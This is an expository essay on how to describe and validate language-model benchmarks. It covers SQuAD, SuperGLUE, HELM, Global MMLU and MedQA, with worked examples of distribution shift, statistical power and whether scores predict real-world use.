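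*Extrapolation* is the step from the construct to performance elsewhere. Sugawara and Tsugita would expect a system that does well on SQuAD to do well on Natural Questions too, a similar benchmark with questions that people typed into Google. If a benchmark's developers don't name its task and data source, nobody can tell which other benchmarks should give similar results, and the makers of a system can report only the benchmarks on which it does well. Researchers usually test models through an API, a channel for requests from other programs, but the same model may perform differently in a chatbot, as *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports.

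The last inference, *utilization*, leads to a decision. The charity intended its test for a tool whose results an adviser would check. A city council that sees only the score might offer the same system directly to tenants. At 91% accuracy, the system returns the wrong clause for nine questions in a hundred. An adviser will probably notice the error, but a tenant may rely on it and miss the deadline for challenging an eviction.

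### Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

Bowman and Dahl propose a shorter list of requirements, aimed at the people who build benchmarks for language understanding.

The first is validity. Good performance on the benchmark should imply robust performance on the task in the relevant domain, so the items have to reflect the full range of words and constructions that people use there. The second is reliable annotation. The labels should be correct, and developers should have a way to deal with genuine disagreement. For example, Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of US English would say no, but some regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. An earlier study they cite found that about 20% of the items in several inference datasets were significantly ambiguous.

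The third criterion is statistical power, the ability to detect a real difference between two systems. A few thousand items are typically enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%, which removes one error in twenty. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items. Finally, a benchmark should reveal harmful social biases and not reward systems for having them.

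In 2021, Bowman and Dahl believed that no benchmark for a broad and difficult language understanding task met all four criteria. The first criterion is especially hard to meet when the description is broad. The charity could plausibly gather the full range of wording in English tenancy agreements, and a housing lawyer could check whether it had succeeded, but nobody could do the same for a benchmark whose stated domain is "English".

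### Evidence-centred benchmark design

A validity argument concerns what an existing score supports. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) starts earlier, with the decisions designers make before there are any scores. It adapts a framework from educational testing into Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design.

Designers first state the intended use: which systems they want to test, who will use the results, and how those people should interpret and use them. They then work through five groups of decisions, called modules. In each module, they must describe their choices, justify them, and support the justification with evidence. The charity would describe its items as real questions from tenants, justify using them because its advisers have to answer such questions, and support this by asking the advisers to review a sample.

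Liu and colleagues turned the framework into a worksheet of 20 questions and completed it for BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, a larger benchmark that initially combined 15 existing datasets.

| Module | What designers have to explain | What Liu and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which abilities they want to measure, and why | SuperGLUE's designers don't define abilities such as causal reasoning |
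| Content | Why the items give evidence of those abilities | HELM's designers reuse BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things, without justifying it |
| Adaptation | How to prompt or train systems for the test | The designers of BoolQ and SuperGLUE leave this to users |
| Assembly | Which of the available items to use | HELM's designers take at most 1,000 items per dataset but don't say exactly how they select them |
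| Evidence | How to score the answers and combine the scores | Designers mostly appeal to standard practice |

The most serious gap concerns SuperGLUE's central claim. SuperGLUE presents COPA, the cause-and-effect task, as a test of causal reasoning. It treats this ability as obviously relevant to general language understanding, but never explains how causal reasoning combines with the other abilities to produce that understanding. Liu and colleagues draw this connection in their diagram of the benchmark as dotted lines with a question mark.

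"General understanding" could mean at least two things, and each calls for different evidence. It could be a single ability that helps with all eight tasks. Systems that do better on one task should then tend to do better on the others, and any varied sample of tasks would be informative. Or it could be a collection of separate abilities. The list of abilities would then have to be complete, and a system that can't handle negation would lack part of general understanding, however well it reasons about causes. SuperGLUE's average fits the first view better, because a high score on one task can make up for a low score on another. But SuperGLUE specifies neither view, so readers can't tell which evidence would count against the claim.

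HELM does better on this point. It breaks its main goal, practical utility, into seven parts, including accuracy, and explains why they matter to someone who uses a system. However, it defines accuracy as an "umbrella term for the standard accuracy-like metric" of each task, which names the measurement but not the ability it is supposed to measure.

Liu and colleagues examined only three benchmarks and relied on the papers that introduced them, not on websites or code, so some of the missing explanations may exist elsewhere. But most readers of a score will not look beyond the paper, and may not read even that.

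### How common the gaps are

In a wider review from November 2025, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly published between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189 articles, and screening these for relevance with the language model GPT-4o mini left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 and recorded how each benchmark's developers had defined, built, scored and justified it.

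Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of all the articles (78.2% × 52.2%) therefore had a widely accepted definition.

A test description can be sound even when its definition is contested. Researchers disagree about what makes a system "harmless", for example, so a developer who writes a harmlessness benchmark has to choose one meaning. A reader who knows which meaning the developer chose can reject it or use the score for that meaning alone. A missing definition is a more serious problem, found in 21.8% of articles.

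The reviewers found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of articles, but they set a low standard, counting even cases in which developers merely suggested that their design captured what users want better than earlier benchmarks. Only 35.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar.

These percentages are approximate. One main reviewer assessed each article, and a second reviewed a random sample of 46. Their agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question with 50% chance agreement, this means they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. But an error of several points in either direction would not change the conclusion that missing and disputed definitions are common at the field's leading conferences.

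### A description for SQuAD

Rajpurkar and colleagues documented the first version of SQuAD unusually well, so a reader can assemble most of a test description from their paper.

| Element | SQuAD, first version (2016) |
|---|---|
| General goal | To measure progress in reading comprehension, with enough examples to train systems |
| Intended task | Given a paragraph and a question about it, select the words in the paragraph that answer the question |
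| Format | No answer options; exact match and F1 against crowdworkers' answers, at least three per test question |
| Data source | 23,215 paragraphs of at least 500 characters from 536 articles, a random sample of the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia; questions by crowdworkers in the United States and Canada who could see the paragraph |
| Knowledge and skills | In 192 hand-labelled examples: differences in sentence structure (64.1%), synonyms (33.3%), combining several sentences (13.6%), world knowledge (9.1%) |
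| Potential application | None given; one possibility is highlighting answers in an encyclopedia article that the user has already found |

The percentages for skills add up to more than 100 because some questions need several skills. These percentages come from the development set, which researchers use while building a system, not from the test set that determines the published score.

A reader can use this description to work out the broadest claim that a score supports. For Alibaba's exact match score of 82.44, the claim would be: "The system selects the same words as a crowdworker about 82% of the time when given a paragraph of at least 500 characters from one of the 10,000 most prominent articles in the English Wikipedia of 2016, and a question that a North American crowdworker wrote while looking at that paragraph."

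A description of what SQuAD tests can cover all 10,000 Wikipedia articles from which its 536 were drawn, including thousands that were never in the test. This is justified because Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the 536 articles at random and also assigned them at random to the training, development and test sets. The description can't extend beyond the 10,000, because they did not choose those at random from everything that people read.

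A description that gives the number of articles as well as the number of questions also helps readers estimate the margin of error. If the roughly 10,000 test questions were independent, the standard error of a score of 82% would be √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.4 percentage points. But the questions come from only about 54 articles, with some 200 questions each, and a system that does poorly on one question about an article on quantum physics will probably do poorly on the next. Suppose the correlation between questions on the same article is 0.02, a modest figure invented for this example. The variance is then larger by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5, and the standard error rises to about 0.9 points. A reader who knew only the number of questions would have too much confidence in the score.

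Any broader claim needs further evidence. To drop the condition that the questioner could see the paragraph, researchers would need questions from people who didn't know the answer. To claim that the system can recognise synonyms, they would need its score on test questions that require recognising synonyms and can't be solved by a shortcut. To claim that the system understands what it reads, they would need evidence for the explanation inference, which Jia and Liang's distractors undermined for the systems of 2017.

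### A benchmark with stated limits

Some developers write such limits into their own papers. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* introduces 1,078 middle school questions and 1,150 high school questions based on widely used US science standards. A language model wrote the questions and three others checked them. The best systems answered 98% of the questions correctly at the first attempt. Noah Schroeder and his co-authors nevertheless describe the scores as evidence of performance, not of underlying competence, and warn against generalising from them too broadly.

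They also checked what the questions left out. One of them, a former science teacher who had not helped create the questions, reviewed 240 and judged that 236 (98%) matched their standard. But none of the 240 included a graph or diagram, and none required interpreting data, although some of the standards require these skills. For example, one standard requires students to use mathematical representations to explain changes in biodiversity. The matching question is about how an invasive species causes native populations to decline, and a system can answer it without any mathematics. The 98% figure is therefore irrelevant to a school that wants help with reading graphs.

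Even these developers don't always keep to their own limits. They put "understanding" in the title and later conclude that a small model can be "capable of understanding secondary science topics". If Chapelle and Voss are right about how people read the names of tests, many more people will read the title than the warning.

### Cost and box-ticking

A full validity argument can take years to develop. *Does an argument-based approach to validity make a difference?* (Chapelle, Enright and Jamieson) draws on experience developing one for TOEFL between 2000 and 2007. Such an effort makes sense for an exam that affects university admissions, but a seven-year study of GLUE would have ended long after systems had saturated it.

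Collecting better data is expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a dataset of 500,000 simple inference items, with ten people labelling each one, would cost more than $1 million at $15 an hour. They expect such investments to remain rare and to favour a few widely studied languages. Liu and colleagues accept that their framework could discourage people from making new benchmarks. Sugawara and Tsugita don't expect every developer to answer all 16 questions on their checklist.

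Most of this expense is for evidence, though. A description costs far less because developers already know where they got their texts, whom they hired and what they asked those people to do. The *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* (2025) by Manna, Li and colleagues puts the description first. It sets out the purpose, intended uses, test takers and language settings for a revised exam that would start in January 2026, along with a plan for the research that would later support them. Benchmark developers could do the same, and leave the more expensive studies for benchmarks that people come to rely on.

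A harder problem is that people may fill in a form without thinking. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks researchers whether the main claims in their abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which presents a method for judging the quality of benchmarks, answers "Yes" and justifies this by rewording the question as a statement. The answer may be true, but a reviewer learns nothing from it. The form's guidelines encourage such replies by warning that reviewers will view a "No" unfavorably.

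Questions that require a specific fact are harder to answer with just "yes". For example, a developer might have to name a skill that the task requires but the test items don't cover. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers who use their checklist publish the answers in an appendix and explain every checklist item they skip. This would at least show readers where to look for problems.

Requirements also need enforcement. SuperGLUE requires researchers to run a gender bias test before they can see their scores on the other tasks, but Bowman and Dahl found that a large majority of papers with SuperGLUE test scores left out the bias result. They propose, among other remedies, that the leaderboard release only a combined score so that researchers can't publish only the favorable results.

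## Naming the task and the data source

A developer can define a task by describing it or by giving examples. In *Targeting the Benchmark*, Schlangen (2020) calls a description such as "decide whether text 1 entails text 2" an *intensional* definition, and a dataset of labelled examples an *extensional* one. The description applies to every possible pair of texts, of which the dataset contains perhaps a few thousand.

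To build the dataset, researchers have to turn the task description into instructions for the people who label the items. Few crowdworkers know the term "entailment", so a researcher might ask whether a situation that fits sentence A would normally fit sentence B too. This wording changes the task a little. "Priya is walking her dog" doesn't logically entail "Priya is outdoors", because she could be in a shopping centre. But people normally walk dogs outdoors, so most workers would probably answer yes.

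Schlangen wants researchers to check the finished dataset against the description. They *verify* it by making sure that each answer is correct, and they *validate* it by arguing that the items together are a good example of the task. Suppose a dataset for describing images contains only photos of giraffes, all with accurate captions. The dataset would pass verification, but a high score would be evidence only of an ability to describe giraffes. Researchers have standard methods for verification, such as measuring how often annotators agree, but none for validation, which makes validation easier to skip.

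### When the dataset becomes the definition

The case for a benchmark usually rests on its description. For example, question answering is treated as a good test of understanding because answering questions about a passage seems to require understanding it. But the score comes from a dataset, as Schlangen points out in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (2023), so this argument supports the score only if the dataset's items cover everything in the description. The description "answering questions about a passage" fits a BoolQ item that asks whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product, given a passage explaining that the Coca-Cola Company bottles it. It also fits a question about why the narrator of a novel lies to her sister, which BoolQ can't include because all its answers are yes or no.

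Problems start when researchers overlook the difference between a task and a dataset, and use the task's name for whatever the best-known dataset contains. In 2016, SQuAD's format, in which every answer is copied from the passage, was one way of testing reading comprehension. *MultiWikiQA* (2025) introduces a benchmark in 306 languages with the words "reading comprehension, also known as extractive question answering", but the second term is the name for SQuAD's format. Like SQuAD, the new benchmark is based on Wikipedia articles, from which a language model wrote all the new benchmark's questions.

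The format suits the purpose that *MultiWikiQA* gives for it, which is finding information in documents. But the new definition of reading comprehension excludes motives, summaries and irony, which the older description included, so nobody can then criticise a benchmark for leaving them out.

Schlangen also proposes a way to find out whether a model has learned a task or only a dataset. Researchers collect a second dataset that fits the same task description but construct its items differently. If a model trained on the first dataset also does well on the second, that is better evidence that it has learned the task. If it does poorly, it may have learned peculiarities of the first dataset, or the two datasets may not test the same task.

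### Two tests with the same name

People who want to use a model for a particular job have a similar problem, because they can rarely tell from a benchmark's name whether its items resemble that job. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this purpose. A user describes a job in ordinary words, and the tool searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites for related ones.

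The tool has a language model, GPT-5 mini, write three sample questions for the job in different formats. It uses these samples because searching for the user's own words works poorly. An item that tests pronoun resolution, for example, seldom contains that phrase. A second model converts the samples and the benchmark items into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and the tool retrieves the items closest to the samples. GPT-5 mini then removes those that are obviously off topic.

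To look for gaps in coverage, Diddee and colleagues took 20 broad skills and had another language model write close variants of each, 120 in all. They ran a search for every variant, and GPT-5 mini judged what share of the results was fully relevant.

| Skill | Variant with the largest relevant share | Variant with the smallest relevant share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a function | Python, 87% | Go, 10% |
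| Debugging code | Syntax errors, 87% | Memory leaks, 27% |
| Translating text | Into Chinese, 60% | Into Arabic, 28% |
| Writing a story | Fantasy, 76% | Historical fiction, 52% |

A company that writes its software in Go would learn little from a high "coding" score on these benchmarks. The percentages are shares of the search results, not of the database. The tool returns a limited number of items, so Python's share could be 87% whether the database held 40 suitable items or 4,000. Go's 10% is more informative, because the tool searched for Go and mostly returned other items. A simple keyword search showed the same general pattern, so it is less likely that the tool itself created the gaps.

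#### What counts as relevant

Ten language processing practitioners also rated results from the tool, though not those in the table. Three of them rated each item as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant. Across five groups of uses, their agreement ranged from 0.10 to 0.29 on Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

The kappa of 0.10 is less worrying than it looks because it comes from searches for topics such as law, where the judges found almost everything relevant. If they had rated 92% of the items relevant and the rest partially relevant, two judges would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.10 would mean that they actually agreed 87% of the time. The 0.11 for broad skills is more concerning because the average rating there was 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.96 for topics, so there was more room for disagreement.

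One disputed item is a question in Spanish about finding the antiderivative of a function. The user's stated aim is to learn differential equations. One judge called the item relevant because solving such equations requires antiderivatives. Another objected that it tests translation as well as mathematics and includes no differential equation. The judges disagree about what the task is, and "learn differential equations" is too short a description to settle the disagreement.

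People also rated the results for broad skills lower than GPT-5 mini did (0.80 versus 0.91), so the exact percentages in the table deserve little weight. The 77-point gap between Python and Go is probably too large for lenient judging to explain.

#### Reversed rankings

Diddee and colleagues then asked whether two sets of items for the same use would rank models in the same order. They took uses that already had a dedicated benchmark and tested eight models both on that benchmark and on the items that their tool had found elsewhere. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. Eight models form 28 pairs, and

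τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ 28.

If the two rankings agree on 21 pairs and disagree on 7, τ is 0.5. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

A ranking based on a few dozen items depends partly on luck, so a low τ could result from the small number of items alone. To account for this, the researchers drew random subsets of the same size from the dedicated benchmark and measured how well they reproduced the full benchmark's ranking. The tool's items did nearly as well as the random subsets for some uses, but for others τ was close to zero or negative even though the random subsets gave stable rankings. Some of the best models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism ranked near the bottom on related items from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose how a text continues.

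After reading the items, Diddee and colleagues suggest three causes:

- **The format or scoring rule changes.** The multiple-choice test asks which gods are associated with a flying elephant, while the HellaSwag item starts a guide to learning about ancient Hinduism that the model has to continue.
- **The benchmarks' designers have different ideas of the skill.** For "solving puzzles", one item asks how many objects to the right of a pencil are not gold. In another, a beginner wants help with a crossword.
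- **The item places the skill in a new context.** For "writing programs", one item asks for code that checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together. Another describes a job interview in which the candidate has already found an algorithm.

Nobody tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time. Some reversals may instead have occurred because the analysis includes uses whose items people rated, on average, as only partially relevant. For example, a model can continue a guide to studying Hinduism without knowing any Hindu gods. All eight models were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Even so, someone choosing between such models would have picked a different one depending on which "Hinduism" items they used.

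### SQuAD with other texts

In BenchBrowser's comparisons, the wording, format, scoring and subject matter can all change at once. To isolate the effect of the data source, researchers have to keep everything else the same. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did this for SQuAD in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*.

The researchers got the original software from SQuAD's creators and built four new test sets. One used different Wikipedia articles from the same list of 10,000 as the original. The others used *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Crowdworkers wrote the questions with the same instructions, web page and time limits as before, for the same hourly pay adjusted for inflation. The researchers also matched the lengths of the passages. They then ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard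 on the new questions, and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves after practising on 500.

| Source of the passages | Questions | Systems' average drop from SQuAD, in F1 points | Researchers' own drop, in F1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

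Miller and colleagues found no sign that systems had become suited to the particular questions in SQuAD's hidden test set, even though developers had spent almost four years trying to raise their scores on it. Scores dropped only slightly on new Wikipedia articles. A SQuAD score was therefore an accurate guide to performance on other prominent Wikipedia articles, as one would hope from a random sample of them.

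SQuAD scores were a poor guide to performance on product reviews. BERT's F1 fell from 92.7 on SQuAD to 80.8 on the reviews, and an older system's fell from 77.2 to 56.2. The reviews weren't much harder for people, whose F1 was still 92.1.

Miller and colleagues mostly failed to explain the drops. Matching different wordings required world knowledge in 18.8% of the sampled questions about Amazon reviews, compared with 8.3% in SQuAD. To see whether such differences mattered, the researchers took each system's SQuAD score on every type of reasoning and recalculated its total using the mix of types in the new test set. This explained almost none of the drop, and differences in the types of answer, such as names or numbers, explained only a small part. A list of the skills in each test would therefore not have predicted the 17-point drop on reviews, so a test description needs to name the data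 source as well.

The order of the systems changed much less than their scores. On average, a system that scored one point higher than another on SQuAD scored 1.36 points higher on Amazon reviews. A shop choosing software to search its reviews could have used the SQuAD leaderboard to find a good candidate, but not to estimate how often it would be right. The ranking had exceptions, such as XLNet, which led on SQuAD but lost nearly 10 F1 points on the *New York Times*, where comparable systems lost far fewer.

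### Newer models and unfamiliar text

Those results describe systems from 2020 and earlier, most of which learned from SQuAD's own training examples. Today's general language models can answer questions without such training, so they depend less on any one dataset. The comparison *Question* (2024) found that systems trained on SQuAD 2.0 mostly outperformed general models on SQuAD 2.0 itself. But Llama 3.1 70B, a general model, beat all of the SQuAD-trained systems on three of five other question answering datasets.

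Even general-purpose models learn from particular texts. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested how accuracy changes as passages become less similar to those texts. They took passages from six benchmarks based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD and BoolQ, and searched Wikipedia's edit histories for other human-written versions that still contained the answer. They then measured how similar each version was to the article in a model's training data. Across eight models, accuracy generally fell with similarity. On BoolQ, the average drop between the most and least similar passages was over 30%. People's accuracy showed no consistent decline, so the edited passages were still answerable.

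For one model, OLMo 2 7B, accuracy on BoolQ fell from 71.1% to 12.5%, far worse than random guessing. This may be because Wu and colleagues removed every question that the model could already answer correctly without the passage. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its original answer would then get every remaining question wrong. The low score is therefore better evidence that the model neglected unfamiliar passages than that it could not understand them.

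*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (September 2026) is closer to Miller and colleagues' design. The researchers trained Qwen-3-8B to extract what two texts share, where they conflict and what only one of them contains. They used two news sources and one source of peer reviews, and left out one source at a time during training. As with SQuAD, how much performance dropped depended on which source was new. The model did almost as well on either news source when it was left out, but its F1 on the peer reviews fell by 4.79 to 6.67 points, depending on the task.

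Who wrote the text matters too. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used a million real requests to OpenAI's models. They trained small models on English requests from one period, group of users or region and tested them on requests from another. With GPT-4o as the judge, these models lost to models trained on the new source in 73% of comparisons on average, and in 88% when the sources were different groups of users. These rates don't measure the drop in accuracy, because a model can lose a comparison by a narrow margin.

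Low scores on an unusual data source are weaker evidence that the source is difficult if nobody has run the same task on a familiar one. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports that several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached average F1 scores of only 0.12 to 0.41 when labelling ethnographic texts. The models may have struggled with these texts in particular, or the labels may be difficult to apply to any text.

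The three studies that measured a drop tested models with at most 14 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues couldn't include the leading commercial models because their method requires access to the training data. The strongest models of late 2026 may lose much less on unfamiliar sources, so quoting these figures as their limits could understate their abilities.

### Data statements and datasheets

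In 2018 the linguist Emily Bender and the information scientist Batya Friedman proposed that every language dataset come with a *data statement*, a standard record of its source. It records why the developers chose these texts and which variety of the language they contain, since "English" could mean Scottish tweets or Indian court rulings. It also gives the age, gender, native language and other relevant characteristics of the people who wrote or spoke the texts and, separately, those of the people who labelled them. Other entries cover the texts' genre and topic, when and where they were produced, whether they were spoken or written, and their intended audience.

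*Datasheets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the same year, take their name from the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. They apply to any dataset, including image datasets. A datasheet explains why the dataset exists and who paid for it, what it contains and what is missing, and how its creators collected, cleaned and labelled it. It also lists suitable and unsuitable uses and names whoever will correct errors. Datasheets give less detail than data statements about language and speakers.

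A data statement for SQuAD would have to describe both the Wikipedia editors who wrote the passages and the North American crowdworkers who wrote the questions. It would also have to correct the original paper's statement that paragraphs have at least 500 characters. Rajpurkar told Miller and colleagues that his team adopted this minimum midway through collection, so the dataset also contains shorter paragraphs.

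### HELM's scenarios

A full data statement can run to several pages, which is too long to print beside every score. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) uses a shorter label, describing each test as a *scenario* with three parts: a task, a domain and a language. The domain covers what kind of text it is, who wrote it or whom it is about, and when it was written. One of the paper's examples is question answering on present-day clinical notes by doctors, in English. Another is detecting toxic language in Egyptian tweets from the internet era, in Arabic.

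The labels make gaps easy to see. For example, HELM's designers found few or no datasets with text by elderly speakers. The labels also make it harder to treat "question answering" as a single test. HELM's designers chose its question answering datasets partly to cover different domains, including Google searches, stories and film scripts, and conversations.

The scheme doesn't record where or how a text was created, such as by hand or by transcribing speech. It also gives each dataset a single domain, taken from its inputs, although the designers acknowledge that inputs and answers can come from different domains. SQuAD's label would be something like "question answering, Wikipedia articles by volunteer editors up to 2016, English", which leaves out the crowdworkers who wrote the questions.

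Nobody can test every combination of task, genre, group of writers and period. HELM has six broad kinds of task, so ten genres, four groups of writers and three periods would already give 6 × 10 × 4 × 3 = 720 scenarios in English alone. Its designers instead tried to cover tasks, domains and varieties of English separately. They admit that this can miss important combinations, such as detecting toxicity in text by members of marginalised groups. A system could be good at detecting toxicity in general and at answering questions about such text, and still wrongly flag the text as toxic.

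### Translated questions

Naming a benchmark's language can also mislead, because translated questions keep their original subject matter. MMLU is a widely used set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from anatomy to US history. Developers often use translations of it to test models in other languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examines what knowledge these questions require.

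Annotators labeled 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject. At least three of them read each question and decided whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. By majority vote, 28% of the questions did. Since every subject supplied 50 questions, small subjects count as much as large ones in this figure. Of the questions that depended on one culture, 86.5% required knowledge of Western culture. Of those that depended on one region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. The instructions for one subject, moral scenarios, tell the model to judge by moral standards in the US.

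A Yoruba translation of such a question tests whether a model knows about American morals and can read about them in Yoruba. An exchange student may need that. The score is weak evidence of how well the model would answer questions that people in Nigeria ask, although it would probably appear under "Yoruba" in a table of results.

Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on the culture-bound questions, on the remaining questions and on the whole sample. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 5.7 models per language changed places when the ranking used only culture-bound questions, and 3.4 when it used only the remaining questions. The remaining questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to be closer to the overall ranking, which explains part of the difference.

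The subjects also differ, with more than half of the culture-bound questions coming from the humanities, compared with a tenth of the others. This probably explains why models, surprisingly, scored higher on the culture-bound questions, since models tend to do better in the humanities and social sciences than in medicine and science. But in a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language, models did worse on the culture-bound ones.

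Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of question separately. A school in Lagos could then ignore a model's scores on American history and still use its scores on algebra.

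## Naming the application and the use of the result

Suppose the school in Lagos finds a model that scores 90% on algebra. It could have the model write worked solutions for a teacher to check, or send them straight to pupils. Assume a correct solution saves the teacher five minutes either way. A wrong one takes ten minutes of her time if she catches it while checking, but an hour of reteaching if it reaches the pupils. If the model is right as often as it was on the test, checked solutions save her an average of 3.5 minutes each (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5), while unchecked ones lose her 1.5 minutes each (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −1.5).

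More generally, let *p* be the model's accuracy, *b* the benefit of a right answer and *h* the harm of a wrong one. Using the model does more good than harm on average if *pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*, or equivalently *p* > *h* ÷ (*b* + *h*). The school needs an accuracy above 67% for checked solutions and above 92% for unchecked ones, so a score of 90% is high enough only for checked solutions.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction for AI agents. It adds that accuracy doesn't show whether a system fails on the same problems every time. The teacher can do the fractions herself if the school's model always gets them wrong, but she has to check everything if it fails on different problems each time.

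### Systems, readers and decisions

The statement of intended use that Liu and colleagues ask for names the systems, the readers and the decision. For an invented medical benchmark, it might read:

"This benchmark tests language models that answer in one message, without searching the web. It is for hospital staff who want a tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors. The staff can use the scores to choose three models for a trial on their own patient records. The scores are not evidence that a model can safely advise patients."

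The sentence about systems matters because the same model may do better with a search engine. Naming the readers shows what knowledge the developers assumed, such as a doctor's ability to recognise an implausible diagnosis.

The decision determines how much evidence the reader needs. A hospital loses some time if it wrongly includes a model in a trial, but it may injure someone if it wrongly offers the model to patients. The decision also determines the right comparison. A tool that is right 70% of the time is an improvement for people who would otherwise guess, but not for people who can call a nurse who is right 90% of the time. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, complain that many evaluations lack a relevant baseline, and ask what the right one would be for people working with AI.

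Some specialists treat these questions as part of validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) lists *consequential validity*, which concerns the real-world effects of how people interpret and use a test.

### Exam questions and hospital records

Medicine has a popular benchmark, a serious use for language models and a large store of records for checking the benchmark against that use. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% used public benchmarks built from medical exams. The most common was MedQA, which consists of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each item describes a patient in a short paragraph, asks a question and offers several answers.

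Alaa and colleagues argue that a score on this exam may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Examiners have refined the exam over decades by observing how people perform, and researchers have compared doctors' scores with their later professional success. A medical student who can name the treatment for a rare disease has probably also learned to read a patient's chart, but nobody can assume the same of a model. Alaa and colleagues therefore want researchers to test the benchmark before they use it to rank models.

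They tried this with records from a large academic medical centre. For each MedQA question, they took the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten patients whose doctors had written it in the "Assessment and Plan" section of their notes. They then tested models on both the questions and the matching patient cases. This tests *criterion validity*, which is how well a test predicts an outcome outside the test.

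The paper's main measure, α, is a model's accuracy on the cases that match the questions it answered correctly. The last column below follows from the other three and is not in the paper. If a model answers a share *m* of the questions correctly and a share *r* of all the cases, its accuracy on the remaining cases is (*r* − *m*α) ÷ (1 − *m*). For PMY MedLlama, this is (0.36 − 0.75 × 0.45) ÷ 0.25 = 0.09. These values are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

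| Model | MedQA questions | All patient cases | Cases matching a question it got right (α) | Cases matching a question it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

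Every model scored lower on the patient cases than on MedQA, and the MedQA scores did not help predict how the models would rank on the cases. Of the 21 possible pairs of models, 9 came out in the same order on both tests, 11 came out in the opposite order, and one pair tied on the cases. A hospital that chose the model with the best MedQA score would have got 36% accuracy on these cases, compared with 48% from Llama 3. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, so its low score may partly reflect caution. But without GPT-4, 7 pairs are still in the same order and 7 in the opposite order. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between the two scores, but enough to show that a hospital shouldn't assume one.

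The results for individual questions are more favorable to MedQA. Alaa and colleagues compare α with each model's accuracy on all cases, see little improvement, and conclude that a correct answer on the benchmark doesn't strongly predict success with similar patients. But the overall accuracy includes the cases used to calculate α, which makes the difference look smaller. The last two columns give a fairer comparison. JSL MedLlama was right on 49% of the cases that matched questions it had answered correctly and on only 18% of the others. Five of the seven models show a gap of at least 17 points, while GPT-4 and Chimera Llama show little. MedQA may therefore indicate reasonably well which topics a given model knows but be a poor guide for choosing between models.

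Alaa and colleagues also say that α should approach 1 if the benchmark predicts perfectly. This is too strict, since a model can recall the same facts in both settings and still score lower on the patient cases. The cases have no answer options, and the models' MedQA scores fell when the researchers added more options. The notes also mention many more medical concepts than MedQA's tidy descriptions, many of them irrelevant to the decision. MedQA contains a disproportionate number of questions about diagnosis, compared with treatment.

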